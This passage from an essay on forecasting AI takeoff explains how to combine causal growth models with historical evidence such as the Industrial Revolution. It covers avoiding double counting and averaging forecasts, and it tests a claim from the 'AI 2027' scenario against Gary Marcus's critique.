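The catalogue is an excellent reference class, with about 390 candidate events so far, but a forecaster of AI takeoff can base a starting probability on at most three or four past transitions.

Unlike the physicist with a dumb hole, the forecaster can study part of the target directly. Bartha describes how researchers study spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling muscles. People have a gene that prevents it and an imperfect backup gene. Mice have no backup, so they never get the disease naturally. By examining patients as well as mice, researchers learned what was missing. They then deleted one copy of the mouse gene and altered the other to resemble the human backup, and the work has led to successful treatments. Economists can't alter the Industrial Revolution, but they can observe AI research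 as laboratories automate it and check whether more research effort still speeds up progress when AI supplies the effort.

Some historical findings would also be more informative than others. Dardashti and colleagues prove that we learn less about black holes from an experiment on a fluid if we are already confident about the fluid's physics, since the result surprises us less. Similarly, another study showing that industrialisation raised English growth would hardly change anyone's forecast. It is still unclear whether farming permanently raised population growth, so we would learn more from a firm answer.

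### Counting the same history twice

Combining a model with history is simple if the two are independent. Here is an example, again with invented numbers.

1. A causal model gives a 30% chance that AI will raise growth tenfold. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43.
2. A historical argument that uses none of the same information has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 0.86, which is a probability of 46%.
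3. Now suppose the modeller had set the strength of the feedback between output and ideas by fitting the model to past growth. The 30% then already reflects much of the historical evidence. If the part that the modeller used was worth a ratio of 1.67, only 2/1.67, or 1.2, remains. The odds become 0.51, and the probability is 34%.

Using the full ratio of 2 in the last case would make the forecast 12 percentage points too high, because it would count some of the history twice.

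Double counting is easy to miss when nobody has formally fitted the model to the past. Modellers may choose an equation because it matches the historical record, or discard an early version because its forecasts looked absurd against it. The best check is to rebuild the model without the historical data and see how much its forecast changes. Where this isn't practical, we can at least check what evidence each argument relies on. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from increasing returns relies on equations they favour partly because they explain past growth. Their argument from the cost of an AI worker relies mainly on chip prices and a guess about how much computation the brain does. Past transitions can therefore provide more additional evidence for the second argument than for the first.

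The remaining ratio can also be below 1. If a modeller fits a hyperbola to growth before 1950, the later slowdown is fresh evidence against the model, even though the rest of the record seemed to support it.

### What each method can correct

History can reveal obstacles that a modeller left out. An economist in 1880 could not have used a standard growth equation to predict that factories would take forty years to adopt electric motors, because the equation has no term for buildings laid out around a steam engine. History also makes it harder to dismiss a large change just because nobody alive has seen one.

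History is also useful as a fallback in case the model is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives explosive growth an 80% chance, but we think there is a 50% chance that the model omits something important. In that case we would rely on history, which we take to suggest 20%. Our overall probability should then be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. This calculation is often more important than small improvements to the model, because doubt about the whole model can easily outweigh doubt about any one parameter.

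Causal models are more useful than history for features with no precedent. No past society had a workforce that could double every ten months, so we can't learn from past societies how such a workforce would affect growth. With a model, we can at least work out the consequences of stated assumptions and see which new facts would change the forecast. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, for example, cheaper AI workers would allow explosive growth at a lower saving rate, whereas Hanson's forecast from growth modes doesn't depend on their price.

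### Is it better to average several forecasts?

Forecasters often have several models and reference classes and no good reason to trust only one, so they could average the estimates. Averages do well when the estimates have different errors, because many of the errors cancel out. In 1906, for example, about 800 people at a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

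Growth forecasts are often wrong in the same ways. Suppose one causal model gives explosive growth a 40% chance, another gives it 10%, and a historical reference class gives it 25%. The average is 25%. If somebody then publishes two slightly different versions of the first model that also give 40%, the average rises to 31%, even though the new versions add no evidence about AI. Forecasters should group models that share data or equations before averaging, but choosing the weights still takes judgement. People who dislike the result can also change it by adding reference classes.

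Averaging growth rates is worse than averaging probabilities. If one model predicts 3% growth and another predicts 30%, the average is 16.5%, which is unlikely under either model. Reporting the probability we give to each outcome is more informative.

Averaging also treats the models as alternatives, when each may be right about a different part of the process. AI research might accelerate as one model predicts while firms adopt AI as slowly as another predicts. We would then need a single model that includes both processes to work out what happens to output.

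It is reasonable to average over several causal models of AI takeoff, because none has been tested nearly as thoroughly as Newton's laws. The engineers who plotted the path of the first moon rocket could rely on those laws, so averaging their calculation with the record of earlier projectiles would plainly have been a mistake.

We should average two forecasts when they are competing answers based on much the same information, and update the first when the second adds information it lacked. An average always lies between the two forecasts, so averaging 30% with 40% gives 35%. But two independent pieces of evidence that point the same way should move us further than either would alone.

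### Testing a claim from *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, opens by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that they give no argument or references for this prediction and no measure of impact.

We first need a testable version of the claim. If impact means the rise in the growth rate, AI would have to exceed Britain's fifteenfold rise, which means growth of more than 30% a year. If it means total growth, a much lower rate would be enough. At the 1.02% a year that Britain had reached by 1850, output per person grows about 2.8-fold in a century, and matching that in ten years would take growth of about 10.7% a year. Kokotajlo may mean something else, since he has argued that AI could determine who holds power before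 it has much effect on output. In that case, the claim could be true even if growth stayed at 2%.

The test here is a tenfold rise in growth by 2035, driven by AI that speeds up AI research. Causal models allow for this but differ on whether the returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. Suppose again that a model puts the probability of the rise at 30%.

The Industrial Revolution shows that growth can rise greatly and stay high. A modeller already knows this, so a ratio of 1.2 is more sensible than 2. But the claim also has a deadline, and the slow spread of steam and electricity is evidence against meeting it. Suppose this record of delay is 0.6 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The ratio should not be much lower, because part of the delay came from replacing equipment, which AI software mostly avoids. The combined ratio of 1.2 × 0.6, or 0.72,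 lowers the probability from 30% to 24%. With these invented numbers, history as a whole makes the claim slightly less probable, although the Industrial Revolution seems to support it.

Marcus is far more sceptical about the scenario's darker ending, in which AI replaces humanity. He supposes that it requires eight separate developments, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 1 in 26 billion. He says he treats the eight as independent for simplicity, but in the scenario each AI system helps to build the next, so an early success makes the later ones more likely. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times as high. Double counting is the same kind of error, since it also treats things that depend on each other as separate.

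His calculation also has little bearing on the opening claim, because AI could transform the economy without following the scenario's plot. Marcus's observation that AI had so far mattered less than mobile phones or the internet is weak evidence too, since early AI agents are also unreliable in the scenario. Evidence about research is more useful. In 2025, Marcus doubted that agents would give real help with AI research by the end of that year. According to OpenAI's figures for October 2026, its agents finished many research tasks unaided. This makes the first step of the scenario's mechanism more probable, though it doesn't show that the returns are high enough for the later steps.

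The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that a change of that size is possible. It is some evidence against such a change within ten years, and it gives no reason to expect a larger one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore need evidence about AI itself to support their claims that its impact will be larger and that it will come within a decade. In particular, they need evidence that progress in AI research speeds up further research enough to overcome the delays that slowed steam and electricity.
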